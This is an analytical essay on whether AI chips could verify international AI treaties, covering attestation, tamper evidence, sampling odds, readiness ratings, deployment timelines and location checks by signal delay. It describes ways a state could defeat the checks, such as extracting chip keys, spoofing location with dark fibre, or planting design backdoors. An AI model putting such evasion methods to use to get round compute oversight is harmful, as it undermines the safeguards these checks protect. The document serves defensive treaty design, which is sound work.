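# Hardware-enabled verification as a sign of whether AI treaties are feasible

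## What a treaty would ask AI chips to prove

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor, such as Nvidia's H100, built for training or running AI models. The companies that train the most capable models link tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips together in data centres. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a security feature in or attached to an AI chip that reports on, or limits, how people use the chip. Some of these mechanisms need new hardware, while others need only new software on features that chips already have. Researchers have proposed that states use them to check on one another. If two rival governments agreed to limit how they train AI models, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and the chips might supply part of it.

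### Why the proposals settle on chips

Chips are easier to track than datasets or algorithms, which anyone can copy and send across the world, because chips are physical objects and few firms can make the best ones. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for fabrication, Nvidia for design, and the Dutch firm ASML for manufacturing equipment. They also cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules on them could leave nearly all other electronics unaffected. Samar Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, gives the usual summary of the case in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Computing power is detectable (large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity), excludable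 (governments can deny people the chips) and quantifiable (the number of operations is a rough proxy for what a model can do).

This may not last. Each year developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability, and Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. If these trends went far enough, a violator would not need a large, visible cluster. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, reply that more efficient methods also help whoever has the most chips, so the most capable models should keep coming from large clusters. This seems right for a treaty on the most capable models. The argument is much weaker for a treaty meant to prevent anyone from having some fixed capability, because the number of chips needed for that capability keeps falling.

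Even where chips are the right thing to watch, an inspector learns little from counting them. Shavit (2023) observed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a useful model and training a dangerous one take the same hardware and may differ only in code and data. Chips also don't emit radiation that a border guard could detect, which Ansari thinks is one of the ways the popular comparison with nuclear inspections fails. So the verifier (the party doing the checking) wants evidence from the chip itself or from something attached to it.

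The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to be able to agree to halt AI development. Its *Summary* of verification research lists three things that evidence is meant to show: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI models can do. The last depends as much on the science of testing models, which MIRI considers immature, as on any chip. The hardware therefore has to show where the chips are, how much they have computed, and whether anyone has interfered with the evidence.

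*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, separates agreements that states could verify with existing equipment from those that would require major investment. It puts rules on data-centre AI in the second group. According to the report, states could verify compliance with these rules within a few years if they make a serious effort.

### How a chip answers a challenge

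Suppose country B wants to check one chip in a data centre in country A. At the factory, the chipmaker burns a secret key into the chip and keeps a record of the matching public key. The secret key and the circuitry that protects it are the root of trust, on which all the chip's other security claims depend. When someone switches the chip on, a small fixed program checks the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) and lets it run only if it carries the chipmaker's valid digital signature.

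Country B now sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The chip bundles this number with a fingerprint of its firmware and the fact B asked for, such as a count of the operations performed since January. It signs the bundle with a key that traces back to the root of trust and sends B the signed statement, called an attestation. B checks the signature against the chipmaker's record, and a match means the reply came from something holding the right key. The random number rules out a recording of an old reply. The fingerprint identifies the program that produced the count, so B can compare it with the program both sides agreed on. B can also time the exchange, which puts an upper limit on how far away the replying device is.

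Staff in country A could still change the count while the chip is running. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this. It is a part of a processor that shields code and data even from the machine's operator. It also protects A, because a program inside it can examine A's model and report one agreed fact without showing B the rest.

The H100 already has fused keys, signed firmware, attestation and a trusted execution environment, and similar features keep unauthorised apps off iPhones and cheats out of multiplayer games. But every step above depends on the secret key never having left the chip, and MIRI warns that current chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it. If country A copied the key into another device at the declared address, it could move the chip to a secret site while country B kept receiving valid replies. A could also sign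 any firmware fingerprint or operation count it liked. Interference with the evidence therefore matters more than either of the other two questions, because if it went undetected, the answers to both would be unreliable.

Nor can an attestation reveal a chip that never replies. B needs a register of chips before it can notice that one is missing.

### A short history

Shavit's 2023 paper, written at Harvard, started from the problem of verifying a treaty. In his scheme, each chip's firmware occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights held in the chip's memory, the owner keeps a transcript of the training run that can explain those fingerprints, and chip-producing countries track who holds which chips. He did not trust attestation to hold against a state because, he wrote, hardware security researchers generally accept that unlimited physical access is enough to undermine it. He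 proposed sending inspectors to examine a random sample of chips, because he reasoned that most hardware attacks damage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applied the idea to export control in January 2024. Its report *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed a security module on every high-end data-centre chip, with enforcement of US export rules as the promising early use and international agreements as a later one. The report estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work. More than 18 months have passed, but that alone does not refute the estimate, which assumed concerted work by the chipmakers. A 2024 working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, then examined particular mechanisms. One was a licence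 that the chip's owner must renew. According to Ansari, a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1% of its performance.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) brought attention back to the treaty problem. It is a proposed security processor that sits with the AI chip in a protected enclosure and checks compliance with agreed rules. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) offered it as a substitute for the trusted third party that rival states lack. They were confident that some version was feasible but openly unsure how secure it could be. In a fuller account from April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggested that the parts might get built because companies want to protect their models from theft and the United States wants to enforce its export controls. Treaties would later build on this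 technology, which others would already have paid for.

That is a sensible way to fund the work, but it means that much of the apparent progress will be on a different and easier problem.

### Export control and treaty verification

In export control, the seller's government checks the buyers. It can more or less trust the chipmaker, because the chipmaker answers to its laws. It can refuse to license a sale or offer a reward. For example, CNAS (2024), in a follow-up that December, proposed that the US Commerce Department define a set of security features that would exempt exported chips from new restrictions. A flawed mechanism is still worth having. As an extra precaution, CNAS's 2024 proposal would have put early licensing firmware on chips that the government already planned to let companies export. If some smugglers got around the firmware, the government would be no worse off.

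A treaty removes most of these advantages. The inspected party owns the chips and keeps them for years in its own buildings, with its own engineers. Aarne and Petrie treat the participating states themselves as the primary attackers. They recommend publishing the details of the inspection system, reasoning that those states would know how it works anyway and secrecy would only keep out independent critics. A flawed mechanism can also do harm under a treaty that it would not do in export control, because a state may have given something up in reliance on it.

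The check also depends on who made the chip. In the example above, country B compared the signature with the chipmaker's record of keys. If the chipmaker is a company in country A, country B has only country A's word that the record is accurate. Country A's government could pressure the company to issue a few thousand spare keys, or to sign firmware that miscounts. In a footnote, Shavit raised a version of this problem where the chipmaker and the chip's owner collude on firmware with a hidden way to turn off the logging. The problem has become more important as China builds up its own chip industry.

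If the chips come from country B instead, country A has to install a sealed device designed by its rival in its most valuable data centres, and it will wonder whether the device can spy on the work or shut it down. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. An open design would help, though they concede that experts can miss a weakness introduced at the design stage, especially in physical defences, where the science is less developed than in cryptography. This worry mostly doesn't matter for export controls, because a buyer who dislikes the device can only decline the chip.

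The treaty setting is easier in one respect than stopping smugglers, because a state that wants to stay in the treaty cares a great deal whether an inspector later finds a chip in pieces, and a smuggler does not. Shavit models the inspected state as a "covert adversary", one that cheats only if it can still appear compliant.

### Three tiers of attacker

Ansari argues that people who ask whether a chip is "tamper-proof" should first ask who would be tampering with it. He distinguishes three tiers.

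Commercial actors want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. They mostly attack the system's logic, by altering poorly protected firmware or disguising one kind of workload as another. Signed firmware and a properly enforced start-up check can in principle counter these attacks, and high-end chips already have both in some form.

Well-resourced non-state actors can physically attack selected chips with commercially available tools. They might work out a chip's secret key by measuring tiny changes in its power draw while it uses the key. Or they might disturb the voltage at the right instant so that a licence check gives the wrong result.

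States have laboratories that can strip a chip down, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari does not think any affordable design will keep them out, but he argues that such attacks scale badly, since working on thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a very capable state. He therefore proposes that a state's chips need not resist every attack, as long as a break-in leaves traces that inspectors can later find. He compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. CNAS had likewise suggested that tamper-evident chips could suffice wherever occasional physical inspections were possible.

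Some arithmetic shows why the argument is attractive. If inspectors examine a random fraction *p* of all chips, each tampered chip escapes selection with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of selecting at least one of *n* tampered chips is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Aarne and Petrie apply this to newly made devices. If one chip in a thousand is sampled, a batch of 1,000 compromised devices has a 63% chance of being caught. Larger violations are harder to hide, even from poor inspectors. If a forbidden training run uses 100,000 tampered chips and inspectors recognise only one in ten of the tampered chips they sample, the effective sampling rate falls to one in ten thousand, but the chance of detection is still above 99.99%.

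The same formula gives a much lower chance of detecting small violations. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker who wants to smuggle a powerful model out of the protected system may need to compromise only one device, which the same sampling would have at most a 0.1% chance of catching. Tamper evidence therefore suits a treaty that limits how much computing a state does, but offers little to one that depends on no model ever leaking.

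The calculation also assumes that tampering leaves a trace. Shavit claimed this only of most hardware attacks, and an attacker may be able to recover a key by measuring a chip's power draw without damaging the chip. If a state found a method that left no trace, the inspectors' recognition rate would be zero, however many chips they sampled. A tamper-evident design therefore has to record attempts to bring measuring instruments close to the chip as well as attempts to cut it open. Nobody knows yet how well the more ambitious designs would do this. Ansari found in April 2026 that no one had fabricated the FlexHEG design or tested it against physical attack. He based his feasibility ratings on the literature rather than on laboratory work or a survey of experts.

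Estimates of when tamper-evident chips could be ready vary with what people count as tamper evidence. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates their feasibility as high, with one to five years of work, but it counts video cameras and seals on the packaging. Scher and Thiergart add that the measure only detects violators, so a treaty would still need some means of enforcement.

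A state could insert a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, so that every chip in a production run carries it. Ansari considers this attack more serious than any tampering with finished chips, and it is the one his standard handles worst. Every chip that inspectors sampled would be compromised, but none would show signs of tampering. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a verifier who distrusts the designer must confirm both that the manufactured chip matches its claimed design and that the design has no backdoor. The first task requires grinding sampled chips down layer by layer and scanning them, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers.

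## Setting milestones and deciding how much each one shows

Forecasts about verification hardware often amount to the claim that chips will be able to verify a treaty by year X. Anyone planning a treaty around that claim needs to find out early if it is turning out to be wrong. RAND researchers developed a method for this kind of problem, and James Dewar and colleagues described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). They wrote it for the US Army after the end of the Cold War had upset the Army's planning assumptions. Dewar expanded it into a book of the same name in 2002.

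Planners start by listing a plan's assumptions. They identify the load-bearing ones, whose failure would force them to redesign the plan, and ask what could make each one fail during the plan's lifetime. For each vulnerable assumption they choose signposts, which are observable events or thresholds that show the assumption growing stronger or weaker. They name the signposts in advance because an optimist can read almost any announcement about chip security as progress. Before they know whether an assumption will hold, planners can also take shaping actions, which try to make it hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for the case where it doesn't.

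How much the claim about chips matters depends on the treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, points out that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. If the claim turned out to be false, a treaty whose inspectors count chips in declared buildings could still work, but one that relies on chips to report their own work from sites no inspector visits could not. Shaping actions would include paying for prototypes and hiring people to attack them. Hedging actions would include training inspectors and setting up whistleblower programmes, which need little new technology.

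The claim is also too vague to test. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues divide verification into four jobs: checking that declared work happened as declared, that it followed the rules, that declared data centres did nothing else, and that nobody ran undeclared data centres. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so a breakthrough on one job may barely change the chance of catching it. Progress on one job is therefore only limited evidence for the whole claim. If each job had an 80% chance of being solved by year X, and the chances were independent, the probability of solving all four would be only 41%. The chances are probably not independent, since better chip security would help with several jobs, so the real figure would be higher for the same inputs.

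### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four tiers of readiness. He bases the tiers on technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale engineers use to describe how far a technology has come from idea to working product.

- Currently deployable (levels 7 to 9): a working prototype or a production system exists.
- Near-term (levels 4 to 6): the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
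- Requires R&D (levels 2 and 3): the idea is technically plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
- Speculative (level 1): there is a concept without a clear way to build it.

His main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Domestic regulators can already use cloud companies' billing records and customer identity checks, but these are little use against a rival government. The mechanisms he considers most important for treaties, such as counting operations on the chip and proving how a model was trained, are still in the third tier.

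Ansari's ratings include exceptions to this pattern. Physical inspection and coarse monitoring of power use can both be deployed now, and both score highly for treaties because they resemble what nuclear inspectors already do. So the gap is mostly in what hardware could show without people on site. Ansari took the more conservative view where sources disagreed, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

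Scher and Thiergart rated many of the same mechanisms and estimated how long each would take to design and put in place. The table shows their ratings and estimates beside Ansari's tiers.

| Mechanism | Ansari's tier | Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable | High feasibility, under 1 year |
| Register of chips and their owners | Near-term | High, under 1 year |
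| Location attestation from signal delay | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | High, 2–4 years |
| Proof that a declared training run took place | Requires R&D | Medium, 1–3 years |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Limits on data exchange between groups of chips | Near-term with outside equipment; speculative inside the chip | High, 1–2 years with outside equipment; Medium, 3–5 years inside the chip |
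| Chips that run only approved jobs | Speculative, with several governments approving | Medium, 2–5 years, with a verifier approving |

Some of the differences arise because the ratings measure different things. Ansari describes where a mechanism stands today. Scher and Thiergart estimate how quickly the world could have it if governments cared as much as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. "High" means they know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means some innovation is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. Ansari's statement that FlexHEG lacks a prototype is therefore compatible with their estimate that it could be ready in two to five years in an emergency.

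The two works mostly agree on location attestation. Both treat signal timing as the easy part and tamper resistance as the hard part. Scher and Thiergart think new chips with better security would take at least two years. Ansari gives two separate ratings instead of one.

They differ more on limiting data exchange between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to share data quickly, whereas a finished model can answer users on a much smaller group. Inspectors could have the owner wire chips into groups of, for example, 128, with only slow links between groups. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if states need verification soon. Ansari cites a warning that the method is becoming less useful because developers are learning to train models over slow connections. Scher and Thiergart concede that such advances could defeat it. The disagreement is largely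 about how training methods will develop, so progress in building the equipment would not settle it.

Baker and colleagues give no timelines. They reviewed the literature, tried to break each mechanism on paper, and interviewed 18 experts in fields including computer security, hardware and international relations. They could outline a plausible answer to every implementation problem they found, but expect states to be able to get around both built-in and attached hardware until research makes substantial progress. They are especially worried about security features inside the AI chip, because engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

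For that reason they see advantages in separate monitoring devices, which designers can optimise for security without slowing the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart also favour attached devices in the near term, but think that mechanisms built into the chip could become more secure after three to five years. Since nobody has shown which approach is more secure, a sensible milestone would accept either.

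The three works agree on a good deal, but they are not fully independent, because the field is small and draws on the same few proposals. Scher and Thiergart thank Baker for feedback or discussion, and Baker and colleagues thank both of them.

The estimates are also older than they look. MIRI notes that Scher and Thiergart's work originally appeared in November 2024. It put secure on-chip mechanisms at least two years away, so November 2026 at the earliest. But that estimate assumed an enormous government effort, and none had begun when Baker and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2025. They found that most of the specific research problems on their list were receiving little or no work. Grants for FlexHEG research came to $4.1 million in 2024, and funders had announced a further $2–10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms in general. The passing of two years without these mechanisms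 is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was wrong, and better evidence that the work has yet to start in earnest.

### How long protected chips would take

CNAS estimated in 2024 that development would take 18 months to four years and, as Ansari reports, that deployment would take another four years to become widespread enough. The total is five and a half to eight years, which Ansari rounds up to "6 to 8+ years". On this estimate, if leading chipmakers began concerted work in December 2026, deployment would be widespread enough between June 2032 and December 2034.

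Of two current projections of AI progress, one falls before that range and the other within it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher, more than four years before the hardware would arrive. About 1,900 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032, according to the site's July 2026 question list. That would be four months after the earliest date for the hardware and two years before the latest.

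The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median expert date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. That date would leave more than 15 years to spare.

These forecasts are about different things. OpenAI's date is a company target, while the institute uses a demanding definition, an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. For planning, the earlier dates deserve more weight than their probability alone would justify, because a treaty meant to prevent a dangerous system has to work before anyone builds it.

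Slow AI progress would also create a problem, because governments can require new security features most easily while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, that concentration and the leverage it gives governments erode by about 2032, and in his optimistic one by about 2036. He does not derive these dates from a model. If the pessimistic scenario is right, even the fastest development schedule leaves no spare time.

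Retrofits could save several years because they avoid waiting for new AI chips to replace old ones. The most ambitious option is to fit a FlexHEG to each existing chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developing the devices would take one to two years, and making and fitting them another year. Work started in December 2026 would then finish between December 2028 and December 2029. However, their table gives two to five years for the main FlexHEG design, which would move the latest finish to December 2031. Scher and Thiergart assume an emergency effort, so their dates aren't directly comparable with those based on CNAS's estimate.

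The job has also grown. Scher and Thiergart put the world's stock of high-performance AI chips in the low millions when they wrote, and fitting today's larger stock could take longer than a year. Simple sensors, such as power meters, would be easier to install, but Baker and colleagues think that precise accounting could require one per chip, or millions in total. One per server rack would be far cheaper but would have a larger margin of error. They also warn that the strongest form of network monitoring could not simply be added to existing hardware, because it would require redesigning proprietary hardware next to the chip.

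Some retrofits also need a place to analyse the evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that combines narrow-purpose devices in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where they can run checks without exposing each other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a facility would take one to six years to develop. Monitoring devices could therefore be ready years before states could make full use of them.

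The quickest equipment-based option on their list is to limit the links between groups of chips. They think this would take one to two years, so it would be ready between December 2027 and December 2028 if work starts in December 2026. It is quicker partly because it accepts more intrusion, as it would require inspectors and cameras inside the data centres, and partly because it would help only against the kinds of training that need fast links.

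### How many chips would remain unprotected

Suppose that from a certain date every new AI chip has the protection a treaty requires. If the world's installed computing power multiplies by *g* each year, the protected share after *t* years is

1 − 1/*g*^*t*

With a doubling every year, *g* is 2 and the protected share after four years is 94%. The calculation leaves out retirements and assumes that manufacturers obey the rule from the first day, which a treaty might have to verify separately.

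Yearly doubling probably understates the growth in computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in early 2026 that total computing power from AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, new chips would bring coverage to 94% after about two years and four months, and to more than 99% after four years. If growth continues near this pace, the four years CNAS allows for deployment look cautious.

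The percentage can mislead, however, because the risk to a treaty depends on how many unprotected chips remain. Ignoring retirements, a starting stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100) would still exist after four years, whether it made up 6% of the total or less than 1%. That is enough for 202 clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Baker and colleagues count the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months as large-scale, so a state would need only a tiny fraction of the old stock to break a rule set at that threshold.

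The unprotected stock also keeps growing while engineers develop the mechanism. If the stock doubles every year, 20.2 million units become 57 million after 18 months of development and 323 million after four years. At Epoch AI's faster rate, they reach 121 million after 18 months. Fast growth raises the protected share once deployment begins, but it also leaves inspectors with more older chips to deal with. This is a good reason to start early, even with an imperfect design.

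Owners retire chips that fail or cost too much to run, which would improve the figures in an honest country. But a state planning to cheat could report old chips as scrapped and move them to a secret site, so retirements help only if someone verifies them. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, but acknowledge that chips already in use would be a challenge. Retrofitting has the same difficulty, since inspectors have to find a chip before they can attach anything to it.

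### Why some events should change a forecast more than others

An event is good evidence for the claim about chips if it is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule lets us calculate how much the event should change our confidence in the claim. The probabilities below are illustrative, not estimates of the real chances.

Suppose someone starts by giving the claim a 20% chance of being true. They then see an event that had a 0.9 chance of happening if the claim is true and a 0.7 chance if it is false. The new probability is

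(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.24

The event has moved the forecast from 20% to only 24%. Now suppose that the event had a 0.5 chance of happening if the claim is true and a 0.05 chance if it is false:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.71

This event moves the forecast to 71%, even though it was less likely to happen in either case. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 10 here and about 1.3 in the earlier example. A law requiring location checks on exported chips would be closer to weak evidence, because legislators could pass it whether or not the checks would stop a state. A long public trial in which skilled attackers fail to break a device would be closer to strong evidence.

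With the same inputs, the forecast drops from 20% to 12% if the strong event does not happen, and to 8% if the weak event does not happen. The drop is larger for the weak event because almost everyone expected it to happen. An easy milestone can therefore be worth watching mainly as a warning, since missing it changes the forecast much more than passing it does.

Forecasters should check whether weak signposts have a common cause before adding them up. Five independent weak signposts would raise the forecast from 20% to 47%. But if a single export-control bill led to a mandate, a company announcement, a pilot programme and two new research grants, treating these as independent would mostly count the bill five times.

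### A milestone for each mechanism

A useful milestone has to be hard to reach if the mechanism doesn't work. It should therefore involve people trying to defeat the mechanism with the same access a state would have to its own chips. Since either state may control the chipmaker, someone outside the company also has to confirm the result.

Baker and colleagues recommend starting with early development and pilots, then running world-class attack trials, then moving to manufacturing and adoption. The milestones below belong to the attack-trial stage, because a pilot with cooperative users would come too early to show much about a treaty, and waiting until most chips have the feature would leave little time to change plans if the feature failed. The trial lengths are judgement calls, and planners could reasonably choose others if they did so before seeing the results.

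| Mechanism | What to observe | Who could confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location attestation | For a year, attackers with physical possession of commercially sold chips try to make a chip they have moved appear to be at its declared site. None succeeds. | Engineers from both rival states, each using timing servers that their own side controls | Someone copies a chip's secret key into another device, or a moved chip passes the check |
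| Usage logging, on the chip or by an off-chip device | Several thousand chips do ordinary work for three months while their owner tries to hide a forbidden training run. The record exposes it. | Inspectors who rerun random samples of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust | The hidden run goes unnoticed, or the margin of error is larger than the run the treaty forbids |
| Tamper-resistant enclosure | For a year, laboratories with state-level equipment attack mass-produced units of a published design. Inspectors who don't know which units the laboratories attacked can pick them out. | National laboratories on both sides, examining units they selected themselves | A laboratory extracts a key without leaving a trace, or finds an attack that works cheaply on every unit |

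## Judging location attestation

Location attestation is evidence, usually from signal delay, that a chip holding a known key is within a certain distance of a known point. It needs less new technology than most other mechanisms, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check for AI chips. Most of the research is therefore about smuggling. An export official wants to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but a treaty inspector may need to distinguish a declared data centre from an undeclared one 30 km away.

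Brass and Aarne drew a similar distinction in 2024 in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They think software alone can show that a chip is outside a forbidden country, and that chips should probably have this feature as soon as possible. But they still see several unresolved problems with locating a chip reliably for any purpose. They count treaty verification among the hardest cases, where the attackers have large resources and may not mind being caught.

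### Why verifiers measure time

A chip could use GPS to report its position, but satellite signals may not reach it inside a data centre, and Brass and Aarne cite researchers who faked GPS signals for about $200. Internet addresses are also poor evidence. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips through exposed monitoring pages whose internet addresses pointed to China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava cautioned that the hardware could be somewhere else, with its traffic routed through China. A smuggler could just as easily make chips in China appear to be elsewhere by routing their traffic through another country.

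Timing is harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light.

### From a key to a distance

A treaty would first need a register of each chip's public key, owner and declared site. The verifier also needs landmarks, which are servers at known places with trusted clocks.

A technical proposal with no named author, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how the rest could work. The owner opens the data centre's firewall so that the landmarks' messages can get through. The chip connects to one landmark, which passes the chip's address to others near the declared site. Each landmark sends about 20 challenges, times the replies, and keeps the shortest time, since congestion can only slow a reply down. The chip's signature ties the reply to the enrolled key.

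The landmark can then work out the greatest distance at which the replying device could be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The calculation halves the round-trip time because the signal travels out and back. Light covers about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds at most 150 km to the possible distance between the chip and the landmark, or 100 km if the signal went through fibre. The calculation uses only the landmark's clock, so the chip's owner can't change the result by adjusting the chip's clock.

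Suppose the register lists a chip in Singapore, but the verifier suspects that someone has moved it to Guangzhou, about 2,600 km away. A signal from a landmark in Singapore would take at least about 17 ms to reach Guangzhou and return at the speed of light, and at least 26 ms through fibre. If the chip's reply arrives after 5 ms, the chip is within 750 km of the landmark and cannot be in Guangzhou. If the reply takes 20 ms, the chip could be in Guangzhou only if the link is faster than fibre, such as radio. If it takes 40 ms, the chip could be in Guangzhou, or in Singapore on a slow connection.

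So a fast reply is strong evidence of where a chip is, but a slow one is weak evidence because the owner can delay replies. Landmarks are therefore useful when they are close to where the chip is supposed to be. A landmark in Hong Kong would do little to show that a chip had not gone to neighboring Guangzhou, because an owner who had moved it to Guangzhou could delay its replies.

Abdou (2018), in *Internet Location Verification*, showed that people could evade the delay-based methods of the time by making delays look either longer or shorter. Added delay can fool a method that estimates the most likely position, by pushing the estimate away from some landmarks, but not a method that uses each delay only as an upper limit on distance. A device can make a delay look shorter by replying before it receives the challenge. A random challenge prevents this because the chip cannot sign a number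 it has not received. Abdou proposed testing a claim that a device is inside a stated region, which suits a treaty because the owner has to declare a site anyway.

The time a chip takes to sign its reply also makes its distance harder to measure. If the landmark doesn't subtract this time, the chip seems further away than it is. If the landmark subtracts 5 ms, a faster device with a copy of the key might sign in 1 ms, and the 4 ms difference would make it seem 600 km closer at light speed. Engineers could time a quick exchange and have the chip sign a record of it afterwards, but the exchange would have to happen inside the chip's protected circuitry, which probably means new hardware.

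### How network delay blurs the distance

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that could travel via Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of the direct distance of about 7,500 km. A round trip along that route through fibre would take at least 110 ms. If the landmark's distance estimate were based on the speed of light in a vacuum, that delay would show only that the sender was within about 16,600 km, more than twice the true distance.

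Brass and Aarne concluded from some experiments with real landmark timings that a light-speed limit might fail to confirm an honest chip's location in more than half of cases. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a LessWrong post, also reports frequent false alarms in a few exercises. If a treaty covered a million chips, a failure rate close to this would make the alarms useless.

One response is to calibrate the limit using landmarks whose distances from one another are known. In the unsigned proposal, landmarks time messages to one another, and the results are used to draw a curve of the greatest distance that normally goes with each delay. About 95% of measurements fall within the curve. Say it allows 80 km per millisecond of round-trip time, rather than the 100 km possible in fibre. A reply after 30 ms would then put the chip within 2,400 km of the landmark and rule out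 Guangzhou, whereas the fibre limit of 3,000 km would not.

But the tighter limit only describes ordinary traffic. With a direct private cable, a chip in Guangzhou might respond in little more than 26 ms, and the curve would wrongly place it within about 2,100 km of Singapore. Brass and Aarne warn about such cable, known as dark fibre, which avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. The unsigned proposal's response is that using it takes a lot of money and specialised knowledge and might be noticed. That makes smugglers less of a concern, but a state can afford a cable. A treaty should use the light-speed limit and accept its false alarms, or find a way to shorten the route.

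Each landmark limits the chip's possible location to a circle around it, and the chip must be inside all the circles, so adding landmarks in different directions leaves a smaller area. More landmarks also make it more likely that at least one has a direct route to the chip. If each landmark had an independent 50% chance of failing, all five out of five would fail about 3% of the time. The real figure would be higher because every message passes through the data centre's own connection, so the failures aren't independent.

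The published accuracy figures are encouraging for export control. According to the unsigned proposal, Kohls and Diaz (2022) located computers in Europe to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 nodes. Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (*BFT-PoLoc*, 2024) achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. Brass and Aarne cite a method with a median error below 10 km where landmarks were plentiful and well placed. However, half of all estimates have errors larger than the median, and Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

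None of this is accurate enough to tell a declared data centre from a secret one 30 km away. At light speed that distance adds only 0.2 ms to the round trip, far less than ordinary variation on the internet. The practical answer is probably to put a landmark inside each declared data centre, with a short cable to the chips. This is possible under a treaty, but mostly not under export control, because the inspected state has agreed to declare its sites. It would still require solving the signing problem, because a timing uncertainty of even one millisecond corresponds to 150 km.

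### Demonstrations and costs

Existing chips can take part in this kind of check. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips, using landmarks on rented Google cloud servers. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill in Congress, also cites working H100 prototypes. Nvidia has since shown customers optional software that estimates a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's own servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

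These examples show that the protocol runs on real hardware. They are much weaker evidence that it resists cheating, because a demonstration with a cooperative owner would probably succeed even if a determined owner could defeat the system.

Estimates of the cost are low. Brass and Aarne estimate that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reported a higher estimate from IAPS of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The H100 demonstration suggests that operators could save money by renting existing servers. Rival states would each want their own network, but running two networks at the top of the range for a year would cost less than buying 1,000 H100s at $30,000 each.

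The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared signal timing with other ways to find smuggled chips, including physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the study with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspection and signal timing met all four criteria.

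Feldgoise and his colleagues then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. Even so, CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine timing with a small number of physical inspections, and Feldgoise says that timing has serious limitations.

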